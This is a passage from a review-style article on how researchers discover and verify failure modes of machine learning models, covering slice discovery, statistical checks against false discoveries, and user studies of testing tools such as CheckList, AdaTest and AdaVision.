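Small samples also produce some wrong verdicts by chance. If a model normally detects an object 80% of the time, a group with no true gap has about a 6% chance of showing a gap of 20 points or more in a sample of 15 photographs, and well under a 1% chance in a sample of 40. If all 136 testable hypotheses had been false and each had only 15 matches, about eight would have passed. Seventy passed, so chance explains little of the overall result. It matters more for individual hypotheses, because a group whose true gap is exactly 20 points will pass about half the time, however many photographs the researchers label.

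### The hypotheses nobody could test

The first search found fewer than 15 matches for 44 of the 180 hypotheses. When Johnson and colleagues searched a different way, they found enough matches for 160 of the 180. The first search had therefore missed photographs that were in the dataset for at least 24 of the 44 groups, which were not as rare as they had seemed.

Discarding hypotheses about groups that really were rare is a serious loss, because models often fail on things that were rare in their training data. A car company might have only a dozen photographs of snow-covered stop signs, and a rule like this would drop the hypothesis about them. But a participant who struggles to describe a muddled slice may write something so specific that few photographs fit it, and such a hypothesis could easily be wrong. Including the discarded hypotheses could therefore have raised or lowered the success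 rate.

Reporting untested hypotheses as a third outcome, alongside correct and wrong, would make this visible. Of the 180 hypotheses participants wrote, 70 were found correct, 66 were found wrong and 44 were untested, so the share that was correct is between 39% and 63%, depending on the untested ones. The 51% that Johnson and colleagues report covers only the 136 hypotheses they could test.

### What to compare the group with

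The choice of reference sample in the fourth step can reverse whether a hypothesis is judged true. Johnson and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 classifier, trained for their 2023 study, on every photograph of each object and separately on the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to the object's name.

| Object | Accuracy on all photographs | Accuracy on the 100 closest to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 76% | 88% |
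| Train | 73% | 81% |
| Giraffe | 83% | 98% |
| Skis | 74% | 62% |
| Broccoli | 58% | 88% |

Suppose someone names a group of broccoli photographs as a failure, and the model detects the broccoli in 60% of them. Compared with the CLIP sample, the gap is 88 − 60 = 28 points, so the hypothesis is correct. But it is wrong if the baseline is all the broccoli photographs, because the gap is then 58 − 60 = −2 points and the model does slightly better on the named group.

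For skis, the reference sample has the opposite effect. A group at 50% would fail because its gap from the CLIP sample would be only 12 points, even though its gap from all the photographs of skis would be 24 points.

The researchers suspected that CLIP favours photographs in which the object is in plain view, which are easier for any model. If they compared the photographs CLIP finds for a hypothesis with all the photographs, this bias would hide real failures. They therefore used CLIP to select both samples, which is supposed to cancel the bias out.

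That works only if both searches are about equally biased. A search for "a photo of broccoli" might return heads that fill the frame, while a search for broccoli on pizza might return whole pizzas with a few small florets. The gap would then partly measure the size of the broccoli. The model may really fail on small broccoli, but that isn't the failure the participant named, and collecting more photographs of pizza might not fix it.

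### How much the search method changes the results

Johnson and colleagues checked their hypotheses in three ways. The first was the procedure above. The second used the same matching photographs but compared them with all the photographs of the object. The third made the same comparison but chose the matching photographs "contrastively", ranking each photograph by how much better it fitted the hypothesis than the object's name alone.

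| Source of the slice | CLIP reference sample | All photographs as reference | Contrastive search, all photographs as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All testable hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Changing only the reference lowered the share of correct hypotheses from 51% to 37%. Changing the search as well raised it to 68%. The 68% figure includes some additional hypotheses, because the contrastive search found enough matches for more of them. Depending on the method, between about a fifth and just over half of the testable hypotheses from the two algorithms' slices were wrong.

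A small experiment shows why the search has such a large effect. The researchers took one hypothesis for each object, such as "a photo of a giraffe with zebras" and "a photo of water skis", and retrieved 80 photographs for each hypothesis with both methods. The model's accuracy was 65% on the photographs from the ordinary search and 35% on those from the contrastive search.

Some of that difference came from photographs that didn't fit the description. A person checked every photograph, and 48% of the ordinary search results matched, compared with 75% of the contrastive ones. Among the matching photographs, the model's accuracy was still 47% with the ordinary search and 30% with the contrastive one. That is a 17-point difference for the same hypotheses, almost as large as the 20-point threshold.

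Each search seems to have its own bias. A CLIP search for a giraffe with zebras may return very clear photographs of giraffes with no zebras. The contrastive search corrects for this by favouring whatever distinguishes a photograph of a giraffe with zebras from an ordinary giraffe photograph, so it may return pictures full of zebras in which the giraffe is small or half hidden. Johnson and colleagues warn that the contrastive search may make the model look worse on a group than it really is.

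With each of these changes, Domino still came first and random errors last, and the difference between them was always statistically significant. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot was significant only with the contrastive search. Coherence and correctness were almost uncorrelated each time (0.06, 0.08 and 0.07). The study therefore gives good evidence about which slices helped people more, but much weaker evidence about how often people were right.

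### Labelling everything instead of searching

An engineer can avoid the bias of a search by labelling a random sample. If one photograph in ten fits the hypothesis, it takes about 400 random photographs to find 40 matches. Doing this separately for 180 hypotheses would take 72,000 judgements, but a team that has narrowed its list to three or four failures could label a sample for each before paying for new data.

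SemSlicer, the tool in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, uses a language model to judge every text in the dataset. The running example is a toxic-comment filter that seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims. An engineer could search for "muslim" or "islam", but would miss comments that refer to the subject in other words. SemSlicer turns the keyword into a yes-or-no question, adds a few worked examples and has the language model answer the question for each comment.

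This avoids the bias of a search but introduces the labeller's errors. For example, SemSlicer counted a comment about the government of Turkey and another about alliances with Saudi Arabia as related to Muslims. Whether those comments belong in that category depends on what the engineer meant by it, so somebody still has to write down rules for what counts and check a sample against them, as Johnson and colleagues did for the category of people feeding giraffes.

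Moderate labelling errors shrink the measured performance gap but don't necessarily hide it. If a fifth of the texts in the group don't belong there, and the model performs on them as it does on texts outside the group, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 16. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* accepts such errors because a moderately accurate slice can still reveal where a model underperforms. This is reasonable for an engineer looking for problems, but a study that scores people's hypotheses against a strict threshold would mark some correct ones wrong.

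### False discoveries among many candidates

Even with perfect labels, checking enough groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Chung and colleagues give the arithmetic for a test that wrongly flags an ordinary group 5% of the time. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^8 \approx 0.34$$

A search through combinations of columns can involve thousands of tests, which can produce false discoveries by chance. Slice Finder limits these using alpha-investing, which gives the search an allowance for error. Each test uses part of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back. The tool also requires a minimum difference in the model's loss, since a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

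A more recent approach creates fake groups to see what chance alone can produce. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) call their version Janus in *Measurement Under Selection*. It starts from a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. The auditor has to fix the rule for choosing these properties before looking at the errors. Janus splits the questions into two parts and, on the first part, calculates how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property.

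Janus then shuffles the yes-and-no labels among the questions. A shuffled property, or decoy, covers as many questions as the original but has no real connection to the errors, so any difference it shows is chance. For a given cutoff τ, Janus estimates what share of the selected properties are false discoveries:

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,\,R(\tau))}$$

*L* is the number of real properties and *K* is the number of decoys. Of these, *R* real properties and *D* decoys show a difference of at least τ. Suppose six of ten real properties and eight of 200 decoys pass. Then about 10/200 × 8 = 0.4 of the six real properties, or 7%, are probably due to chance. Janus uses the lowest cutoff τ that keeps this percentage at or below 10%. It then checks the surviving properties on the second part of the data, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least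 ten points.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on a failure they had built in. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, had to find renewal codes in a set of linked tables. It was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. Janus confirmed six patterns, but five of these involved the long chains and so described the same failure.

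Results on LongBench v2, a public benchmark, show that the first part of the data can be misleading. The same model answered 115 of the benchmark's questions about documents and got 59 wrong. In one analysis of 34 properties, 20 showed a difference in error rate of at least ten points on the first part. Only one exceeded the cutoff set by the decoys: questions whose documents mentioned many names had an error rate 36 points *lower*. On the second part, that difference shrank to five points. An auditor who looked only at the first part could have tried to explain 20 patterns, none of which was a confirmed failure.

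Some of the 20 patterns may still be real, because the samples were small and Janus rarely detects moderate failures in samples of this size. In simulations with 115 questions, it confirmed a real 15-point difference only 3.8% of the time, and it reached an 80% success rate only when the difference was about 46 points. An audit like this could easily miss a failure that Johnson and colleagues would count as correct.

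The decoys themselves seem to add little. Repantis and colleagues compared them with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, then counted how often each method still reported one. With the LongBench settings, Janus reported a false pattern 8.5% of the time and the standard procedure 1.4%. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut Janus's rate by more than half. Checking on separate data, which doesn't require decoys, helped both methods.

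Janus has not been tested with people. The researchers chose the properties, and nobody had to interpret the output. Its rule about data still applies directly to human studies. If participants form hypotheses by looking at errors, Janus requires those errors to come from outside both parts of the data, so a study would need three sets of examples: one to show participants, one to select the promising hypotheses and one to confirm them. If the researchers plan to test every hypothesis, they can skip the selection and use two sets with a standard correction.

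### Checking a trend instead of a gap

*GH-ESD* tests its hypotheses without sorting images into those that match and those that don't. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, looks at a marked region of an image and answers yes or no to whether it fits the hypothesis. The matching score compares how strongly the model favours each answer:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

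The *z* values are the model's raw scores for the two words, so *c* runs from 0 for a firm no to 1 for a firm yes. If the hypothesis names a real failure, errors should become more common as *c* rises. *GH-ESD* sorts the regions with *c* above 0.5, slides a window along them and fits a line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if any line has a slope above 0.2.

"Dumpsters that look like trucks" showed a clear trend and passed, "very distant cars" showed no consistent trend, and "cars severely occluded by trees" had too few examples to judge. On its own benchmark, the method scored 3.7% higher on average than a simple error-rate threshold, using a measure that combines missed failures and false ones.

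Taking the steepest window brings back the problem of picking the largest of many results. A window may contain as few as five regions. If their scores run evenly from 0.90 to 0.94 and the top two happen to be errors, the slope is 30, far above the cutoff. A second version of the test looks safer because it requires a strong and statistically significant correlation. It did about as well on the benchmark (0.78 versus 0.77), and its results held up under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

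A trend is also different from a performance gap. Suppose a detector misses 30% of all cars, and its error rate on muddy cars rises steadily from 20% for the weakest matches to 40% for the strongest. If the match scores are evenly spread, the detector also misses 30% of muddy cars overall, so the gap is zero by the formula of Johnson and colleagues.

The benchmark makes false discoveries less likely than they would be in practice. Three experienced computer vision researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 groups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to them. The researchers then replaced predictions outside those groups with the correct answers. All remaining errors therefore fall within known groups, but this also removes the scattered errors that could make an ordinary group look like a real failure.

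Those experts and annotators built the test, but nobody studied them or anyone else using the method. *GH-ESD* presents an interactive tool in which people develop hypotheses in a chat, choose which ones to check and see a chart of the result. The example chart plots accuracy, so a failure appears as a falling line, whereas the paper's own charts plot errors, so a failure appears as a rising line. The paper reports no test of whether users read these charts correctly or choose better hypotheses with them.

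## Comparing tools that let people steer the search for failures

Unlike a fixed slice, an adaptive testing tool lets someone who suspects that a model fails on photographs of giraffes beside fences request more of them and test the model on them. In controlled studies from 2020 to 2023, people always found more failures with the newer tool, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the baseline and on what researchers counted as a failure.

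### A list of things to try

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for testing language models. CheckList isn't adaptive, but it was later used as the baseline for AdaTest. It gives testers a list of capabilities that most language models need, such as handling negation, typos, synonyms and the order of events. It also has templates, so a tester can write "I didn't love the food", mark the words that can change, and get hundreds of variations.

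All 18 participants had taken a graduate course in language processing or had equivalent experience. They had two hours, including time for instructions, to test BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The researchers had trained it to judge whether two Quora questions were duplicates. A third of the participants got no help, a third got the list, and a third got the list and the templates.

| Average per participant | No help | List only | List and templates |
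|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of aids found almost three times as many bugs as people with none. Nearly all of that gain came from the list, just a page of suggestions. The templates multiplied the number of examples in each test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance with six people in each group.

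The unaided group had also been told to explore different capabilities, but not which ones, and they kept mostly to vocabulary, synonyms and typos. Only one of the six had worked on this task before, so the study shows how a list affects people who are new to a problem. An engineer who has spent a year on duplicate questions might already know most of the list.

Participants decided for themselves what counted as a bug by rating the severity of each test's failures from 1 to 5. The table shows the number of tests they rated 3 or higher. To check these ratings, Ribeiro and colleagues asked one person who had written no tests to rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly the same.

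They also held a five-hour session with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model. The team thought of about 30 tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs they hadn't known about. These engineers knew their model well, so the session suggests that the method is useful to experienced practitioners as well as beginners. But there was no comparison group, and the team might have found new bugs with any method if they had spent five hours on concentrated testing.

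The CheckList study counted each failed test as one bug, even if BERT failed on 150 sentences in a test of negation. The AdaTest studies counted individual sentences, so their larger multiples don't mean that AdaTest's advantage over CheckList was bigger than CheckList's advantage over no help.

### How AdaTest searches

AdaTest divides the work between a person and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Ribeiro and Lundberg explain it with Microsoft's sentiment model. The tester opens a topic called "Sensitive" and adds a few sentences about people's identities that the model should not label as negative. At first the model passes all of them. The loop then runs as follows:

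1. The software picks seven sentences from the topic, favouring those that the model fails or comes close to failing. It adds some randomness and avoids picking sentences that are too alike.
2. It puts the sentences into a prompt as a list, usually with the worst failures last, where they influence GPT-3 most. GPT-3 continues the list with new sentences.
3. The software runs the sentiment model on all the new sentences and sorts them by how strongly the model leans towards "negative".
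4. The tester reads the top few and keeps the valid ones. "I am a racial minority" is valid, because the model calls it negative and shouldn't. "I am tired of being silenced" isn't, because it really is negative.
5. The sentences the tester keeps become candidates for the next prompt.

The tester can also sort sentences into narrower topics. In the example, the tester opens a topic on immigration, where the model has so far only come close to failing. The next round produces clear failures, such as "I am an undocumented new hire".

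Step 4 keeps the search focused on model failures. Many of the highest-scoring sentences really are negative, and if a person didn't remove them, GPT-3 would soon be writing complaints that the model labels correctly.

One participant searched for failures on negated praise. They accepted four suggestions in turn, and the model's confidence that the text was *positive* rose with each one, from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a complaint about pizza, 0.6 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

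Few people would guess that a model could handle the first sentence but get the last one so wrong. Microsoft describes such bugs in its account of AdaTest as obvious once seen but hard to find by hand, because they depend on very specific phrasing.

### Ten experts and five times as many failures

In their first study, Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people from industry and academia with a background in machine learning and language processing. Each participant used both AdaTest and CheckList to test Microsoft's sentiment model and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that suggested the next word of a sentence. They tested each model on two topics with each tool, for a total of eight tasks. Each task started with four sentences that the model handled correctly, and participants had eight minutes to find as many failures on the topic as they could.

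Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The advantage held for every topic, and a participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test.

The researchers randomized the order of the tools and built a matching web interface for CheckList that showed the model's answers immediately, so neither the order nor a more pleasant interface explains AdaTest's advantage.

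The conditions still suited AdaTest better than CheckList. A CheckList template takes time to plan but then produces many similar sentences at once. Participants had only eight minutes, and the researchers didn't count near-duplicates, which probably excluded much of what a template produces. In the 2020 study, people had two hours and a whole template counted as one test. The difference between the tools might be much smaller for a team with an afternoon to use them.

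The failures may also be rare in ordinary use. Earlier CheckList tests of the same model found error rates of 4% on clearly positive sentences and 0% on negated praise, yet participants found many failures in both topics. The model labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral. Finding such sentences quickly is useful, but it is weak evidence of how often customers will encounter failures.

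### Twenty-four non-experts and a fixed order

The second study had 24 participants from the United States with no background in programming, data science or machine learning. Half called themselves progressive and half conservative. They tested the Perspective API, a model that scores comments for toxicity, by looking for acceptable political statements that it would flag as toxic. Each person did this once for left-wing opinions and once for right-wing ones.

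For each topic, participants spent five minutes writing their own test sentences in an improved version of the Dynabench interface that updated the model's score at every keystroke. They then spent ten minutes with AdaTest and found failures about ten times as fast.

Participants always used AdaTest second, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated how much by looking at Dynabench alone. Participants found failures with it up to 2.5 times as fast on their second topic as on their first, which the researchers treat as a loose upper bound on the effect of learning. Even if practice sped participants up by that much, AdaTest would still be about four times as fast (10 / 2.5).

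That bound is generous in one way, because participants had 15 minutes of practice before they returned to Dynabench for the second topic, but only five before they first used AdaTest. But it may miss what people learn about a particular topic. If a participant discovers after four minutes that the model flags almost any sentence containing "abortion", they can use this straight away in the AdaTest session on the same topic. It may help them less when they return to Dynabench to write opinions for the other side, so the 2.5 would not fully reflect it.

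Learning of this kind is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, but the study can't rule it out. Having half the participants start with AdaTest would have solved the problem. In a more recent study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 students looked for failures in an AI shopping agent, with 35 using the baseline first and 36 using the new tool first.

### Who decides that a failure is valid

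Non-experts in the AdaTest study were supposed to accept only statements they would feel comfortable posting online. When they tested the other side's opinions, they had to imagine what someone on that side would find appropriate.

Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited six more people to check the results. Each looked at failures for their own political perspective and said whether they could see themselves posting such a statement. They approved tests written by people who shared their perspective about twice as often as tests written by people pretending to share it.

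This affects any count of failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a progressive tester finds 20 sentences on each topic that the model seems to flag wrongly, and the checkers approve 16 of the left-wing sentences but only eight of the right-wing ones. By raw count, the tester does equally well on both topics, but the checkers rejected 12 of the 20 apparent failures on right-wing speech. A company that retrained its model on all 20 would teach it to accept statements that conservatives themselves consider inappropriate.

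The published check compares two kinds of tester, but it would also be useful to compare the two tools this way. AdaTest users only have to accept sentences that GPT-3 has written, so they may be less careful about what they include than Dynabench users, who write each sentence themselves. If so, some of AdaTest's tenfold advantage would consist of sentences that nobody would post.

### Many failures or one fault

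In a smaller trial, one bilingual speaker with no technical background looked for translations in which a commercial English-to-Portuguese system gave people the wrong gender, such as a wife described with the masculine word for "doctor". In 20 minutes, divided between the two tools, the speaker found four such errors with a Dynabench-style interface and 32 with AdaTest.

The speaker found 32 failures with AdaTest and four without it, but all 32 were examples of one fault, which they had already found without AdaTest. The 28 extra examples would be very useful to an engineer who plans to fix the translator by training it on the failures, but they may be of very little use to a manager who has to decide whether it is ready to release.

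Ribeiro and Lundberg looked at variety in this trial. Without AdaTest, the speaker tried 15 subjects and 11 predicates, all about family members and jobs. The bugs the speaker found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates, and one involved a woman in a red dress who was somebody's best friend. So AdaTest helped the speaker see how widely the fault extended, which readers can't tell from the number 32.

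People tend to look for failures close to the ones they already know. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) presents Weaver, a tool that tries to counter this habit. Weaver uses a language model to map the concepts related to a task, then recommends a varied selection to the tester. AdaTest may strengthen the habit, because each round of suggestions starts from what the tester kept in earlier rounds.

Some evidence suggests that testers can stop this kind of search too early, because a lack of new failures may only reflect the limits of the tool. Ribeiro and Lundberg used AdaTest to find and fix bugs in six concepts, stopping when new failures became hard to find. One concept was that asking how to become more patient is the same as asking how to become less irritable. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, took that data and continued the search with CoDev, a tool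 that trains a small model on a single concept and then looks for sentences on which the small model and the main model disagree. They quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each concept.

More recent work on automated testing tries to count types of failure. *STELLAR* (2026) grouped the failures that several search methods had found in NaviQA-II, an application built on a language model. The researchers read samples from each group and named the type of failure, and a testing expert judged only two of the types to be new. The expert considered most of the failures severe, so finding them again had some value, but a count of failures alone would have greatly overstated what the search discovered.

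Software can also group failures, but the number of groups is hard to interpret. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that models with higher error rates also had more clusters of failures (a correlation of 0.86), and took this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but a clustering algorithm often finds more clusters when it is given more failures, so the same correlation could appear among models whose failures were equally varied.

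### Searching photographs with AdaVision

Gao and colleagues' AdaVision has the same kind of loop as AdaTest, but it searches a web collection for photographs instead of having GPT-3 write sentences. Later searches combine the typed words with photographs that the tester has marked.

The software randomly picks up to three of those photographs, and is more likely to pick ones that the model got wrong with high confidence. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answer, from 0 to 1, a photograph the model failed on gets a weight of 1 + *c* and one it passed on gets 1 − *c*. Suppose the tester has marked three photographs: a failure at 90% confidence, a failure at 50% and a pass at 60%. Their weights are 1.9, 1.5 and 0.4, so their chances of being picked on a single draw are 50%, 39% and 11%.

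It then blends the chosen photographs' CLIP embeddings into one, *q*ᵢ, and combines this with the embedding of the typed words, *q*ₜ:

$$q=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_i+\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_t$$

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search mostly follows the words when λ is close to 1, and looks for photographs that resemble the earlier failures, regardless of the words, when λ is close to 0. If the detector has missed two signs in the snow, the next results will probably contain more snow.

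Two other features reduce the tester's work. Small classifiers, trained on the tester's marks, predict which new photographs are failures and which are off-topic, so that likely failures appear first. GPT-3 suggests new topics when prompted, for example, for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

### Forty participants and three features

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from academia and industry who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. Each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a "non-adaptive" version, in random order. They tested a different category in each round, such as bananas and then brooms, so they couldn't reuse failures from the first round. Each round lasted 15 or 20 minutes.

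People found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. The researchers report the difference for each task as an effect size, *d*:

| Task | Model | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object in a photograph | ViT-H/14 | 16 | 0.588 |
| Detecting bicycles or stop signs | Google Cloud Vision | 16 | 0.882 |
| Writing captions | OFA-Huge | 8 | 0.967 |

Judging by the published statistics, *d* is the average difference between a person's two rounds, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 72% of people would find more failures with AdaVision at an effect of 0.588, and about 83% at 0.967. All three effects were statistically significant, but the last one comes from only eight people, so its true size could be much smaller or larger.

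The researchers took more care than most to stop participants from collecting many examples of the same fault. They told participants to move to a new topic after finding eight failures in the detection task or ten in the others, and counted a topic as a bug once it reached that number. With AdaVision, 12 of the 40 participants found two or more bugs, compared with one of 40 in the non-adaptive round. These counts are better evidence of useful discovery than the total number of failures, and the difference between the rounds is too large to attribute to chance.

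Finding bugs was still hard with AdaVision. Twelve people found none using it, compared with 24 without it. Participants rated the difficulty at 3.05 out of 5 with AdaVision and 4.10 without.

The non-adaptive version had no automatic labels, no suggested topics and no way to search from marked photographs. Participants could still type a phrase, see matching photographs and check the model's answers. This is a strong baseline, since many engineers don't have even that much. But because all three features were removed at once, the study can't show which of them helped.

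A separate experiment tested the first feature alone. For each of 12 broad topics, the researchers retrieved 100 photographs with and without the help of marked photographs, and found more failures when they used the marked photographs. One author labelled all the results and the experiment had no participants, so it shows that the search works, but not how much it contributed to the improvement in the study with participants. The suggested topics may have helped people more in finding several different bugs. Of the 34 participants who used them, 24 said they were helpful.

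*Vipera* (2025) compared a full tool for auditing image generators with three cut-down versions, using participants who tested Stable Diffusion XL. This is more informative than testing only the full tool because it can help show which features are useful. Anyone building a similar tool needs to know this, since the features cost different amounts to build and run.

### People with AdaVision against Domino's captions

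Gao and colleagues also compared what people found using AdaVision with what Domino found by itself. They used six ImageNet categories (banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle) and two classifiers, ViT-H/14 and the older, weaker ResNet-50.

Domino grouped ImageNet's validation photographs into slices and produced five captions per category. In one version, BERT filled the gaps in phrases such as "a photo of banana and ...", and Domino chose the phrase that best matched the slice. In the other, the image captioning model OFA described each photograph in the slice, and Domino kept the most representative description. The researchers also took the five AdaVision topics with the most failures in each category, which people had found while testing ViT-H/14, and reused them for ResNet-50.

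They then searched the web collection for each caption or topic and labelled the first 50 new photographs that fitted it. A photograph counted as a failure if the model named an object that wasn't in it.

| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phrase, such as "a photo of banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
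| Domino with OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The averages leave out the nonsensical and off-target captions (61.6% of the BERT captions and 33.3% of the OFA ones). This makes Domino look better than it would in practice, because an engineer would have to read those captions too. According to the published lists, only 12 of the BERT captions for ViT-H/14 were coherent, and the researchers could find no photographs for one of them, "a photo of munitions and broom". The 8.6% is therefore an average over about 11 captions, none of which is about sandals.

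Other choices favoured AdaVision. One of the authors ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, so ten of the 30 topics came from someone who knew the tool far better than a normal user. The published averages don't separate these ten from the rest. Choosing the five topics with the most failures also helped AdaVision, although Domino also returned only its five highest-ranked slices.

AdaVision's users had also searched the same web collection that supplied the new photographs, but this overlap had a limited effect. For their later work on repairing the model, the researchers collected photographs for the same 30 topics from Google Images, and ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3% of these photographs. This rate is somewhat lower than on the web collection but far higher than for Domino's captions.

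The biggest difference between the two methods is that one had a person work on each category for 20 minutes. The person could test an idea, see that the model succeeded, and change the description. Domino could not revise its descriptions this way. Its caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" described a coherent group of photographs, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new photographs that matched it. A person might have noticed that the chair made no difference and looked for something else.

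Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's failure rates are close to those of the baselines. This is a little harsh for ViT-H/14, where Domino's coherent captions had about six times the failure rate of the generic phrase. Domino also produced at least one very good caption. For ResNet-50 it suggested "a lemon with a smiley face drawn on it", the same phrase the paper uses elsewhere as an example of a topic on which ViT-H/14 often fails.

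### Why Domino did well in one study and badly in another

In the study by Johnson and colleagues, 73% of the testable hypotheses that people wrote from Domino's slices were correct. Domino did badly here, but the two studies tested different things, and *HiBug2* notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate such methods.

| | Johnson and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who described the slices | Students | BERT or OFA |
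| Model | ResNet-18, which missed 17% to 42% of each object | ViT-H/14 and ResNet-50 |
| Domino's weight on errors (γ) | 10 | 40 |
| Source of matching photographs | The COCO photographs that Domino had searched | A web collection |
| Result | Share of descriptions with a gap of at least 20 points | Average failure rate |

The results are in different units: Domino's 8.6% is a failure rate, not the share of its captions that were correct. Subtracting the failure rate for the generic phrase gives a rough average performance gap, which allows a more direct comparison. For ViT-H/14, the average gap was six or seven points for Domino's captions and 27 for AdaVision's topics, so most of Domino's captions would probably fail the 20-point test.

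That test is also much harder to pass with a strong model. If a model fails on 1% of ordinary photographs and 10% of those in some group, the group is ten times as risky, but the gap is only nine percentage points. If a weaker model's failure rates are 30% and 55%, the hypothesis passes easily, although the risk is less than double.

A strong model also gives Domino few errors to group. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per category, and ViT-H/14 got about 11% of them wrong in these six categories, leaving about six errors per category to divide among five slices. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the random-error baseline alone used 80 different errors for each object. When Gao and colleagues ran Domino at its usual setting of γ = 10, its slices contained no errors. Raising γ to 40 brought in errors but made the slices less coherent, and they found that higher values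 made the slices too incoherent.

The automatic captions must have made things worse. Johnson and colleagues' participants could compare a slice's failures with photographs that the model had got right, but Domino's captioning methods looked for a phrase that fitted the whole slice, without checking whether it distinguished the failures from the successes. People make mistakes in this task too, but the methods sometimes produced nonsense that people wouldn't write, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

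Using web photographs was also a stricter test. A description based on a few unusual COCO photographs may still hold up when researchers look for matches in COCO, especially if they find some of the same photographs again, but it is less likely to hold up on photographs from elsewhere.

ResNet-50 made about twice as many errors on the ImageNet photographs as ViT-H/14, yet Domino's captions still had average gaps of only about five and ten points. Using a moderately weaker model was therefore not enough to make the method work well. But even ResNet-50 made only about a dozen errors per category, so these results don't show whether the captions or the shortage of errors hurt Domino's results more. Asking people to describe the same slices would help to separate the two explanations, because better descriptions would raise the failure rates only if the slices contained a real pattern.

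## Observing practitioners at work with failure-analysis tools

Researchers run think-aloud studies to learn why someone dropped a promising idea or trusted a weak one, which a count of failures doesn't show. Participants say what they are thinking as they work, while the researchers record their voices and screens. For example, if a tester saved six arithmetic errors, the recording might show that the tester also tried 15 sums that the model got right and saved none of them.

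Researchers often study the recordings through thematic analysis. They label passages of the transcripts with short descriptions, called codes, and group the codes into themes. For *Divisi*, a tool that finds subgroups in tables of data, two researchers each coded all 13 session transcripts and discussed their disagreements. They sorted the resulting 483 codes into broader categories.

These studies are small and usually have no comparison group. If four of ten participants struggle with a feature, the difficulty is real, but the proportion could be very different in another group, and the same four might have struggled just as much with another tool. Counts from a controlled experiment are better for comparing tools. Having to explain each step may also make participants more careful than usual.

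### From surprise to assessment

Several of these studies treat debugging as sensemaking, the work of gathering scattered information and organising it into an explanation. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, used this idea to describe how data scientists come to understand a model. Their account has four stages, which someone testing a question-answering bot might go through like this:

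1. Surprise: the bot answers a question by repeating it.
2. Schemas: the tester puts similar cases in a folder and sorts them.
3. Hypotheses: the tester guesses that the bot repeats questions it can't answer, and tries more of them.
4. Assessment: the tester decides what this means for the bot as a whole, such as whether it is ready for customers.

A slice discovery algorithm automates much of the first two stages by finding and grouping errors. With an interactive tool, people can start at any stage and go back to earlier ones.

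The researchers also used the framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that handle images and text. Ten data scientists used it to choose an image-captioning model, and the researchers found that its workflow matched how the participants thought. But a tool built around the framework's stages would lead its users through them anyway, so the match is weak evidence that people work this way without it.

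### Twelve people with AdaTest++

AdaTest, which writes new test sentences similar to those its user has kept, gives users little control over where the search goes next. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave them more in AdaTest++, a modified version presented in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. Users can type a request such as "Write sentences about friendship". They can also see a tree of all the topics so far, with the number of passes and failures in each, and mark a result "Not sure" as well as pass or fail.

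Six researchers with more than seven years' experience in the societal impacts of algorithms tried the tool first. They spent 20 minutes testing a sentiment classifier from scratch, then another 20 building on known failures. They often began with what they already knew about such models, for example that negation causes errors. They also formed hypotheses from single errors. When the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert guessed that it would misclassify any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

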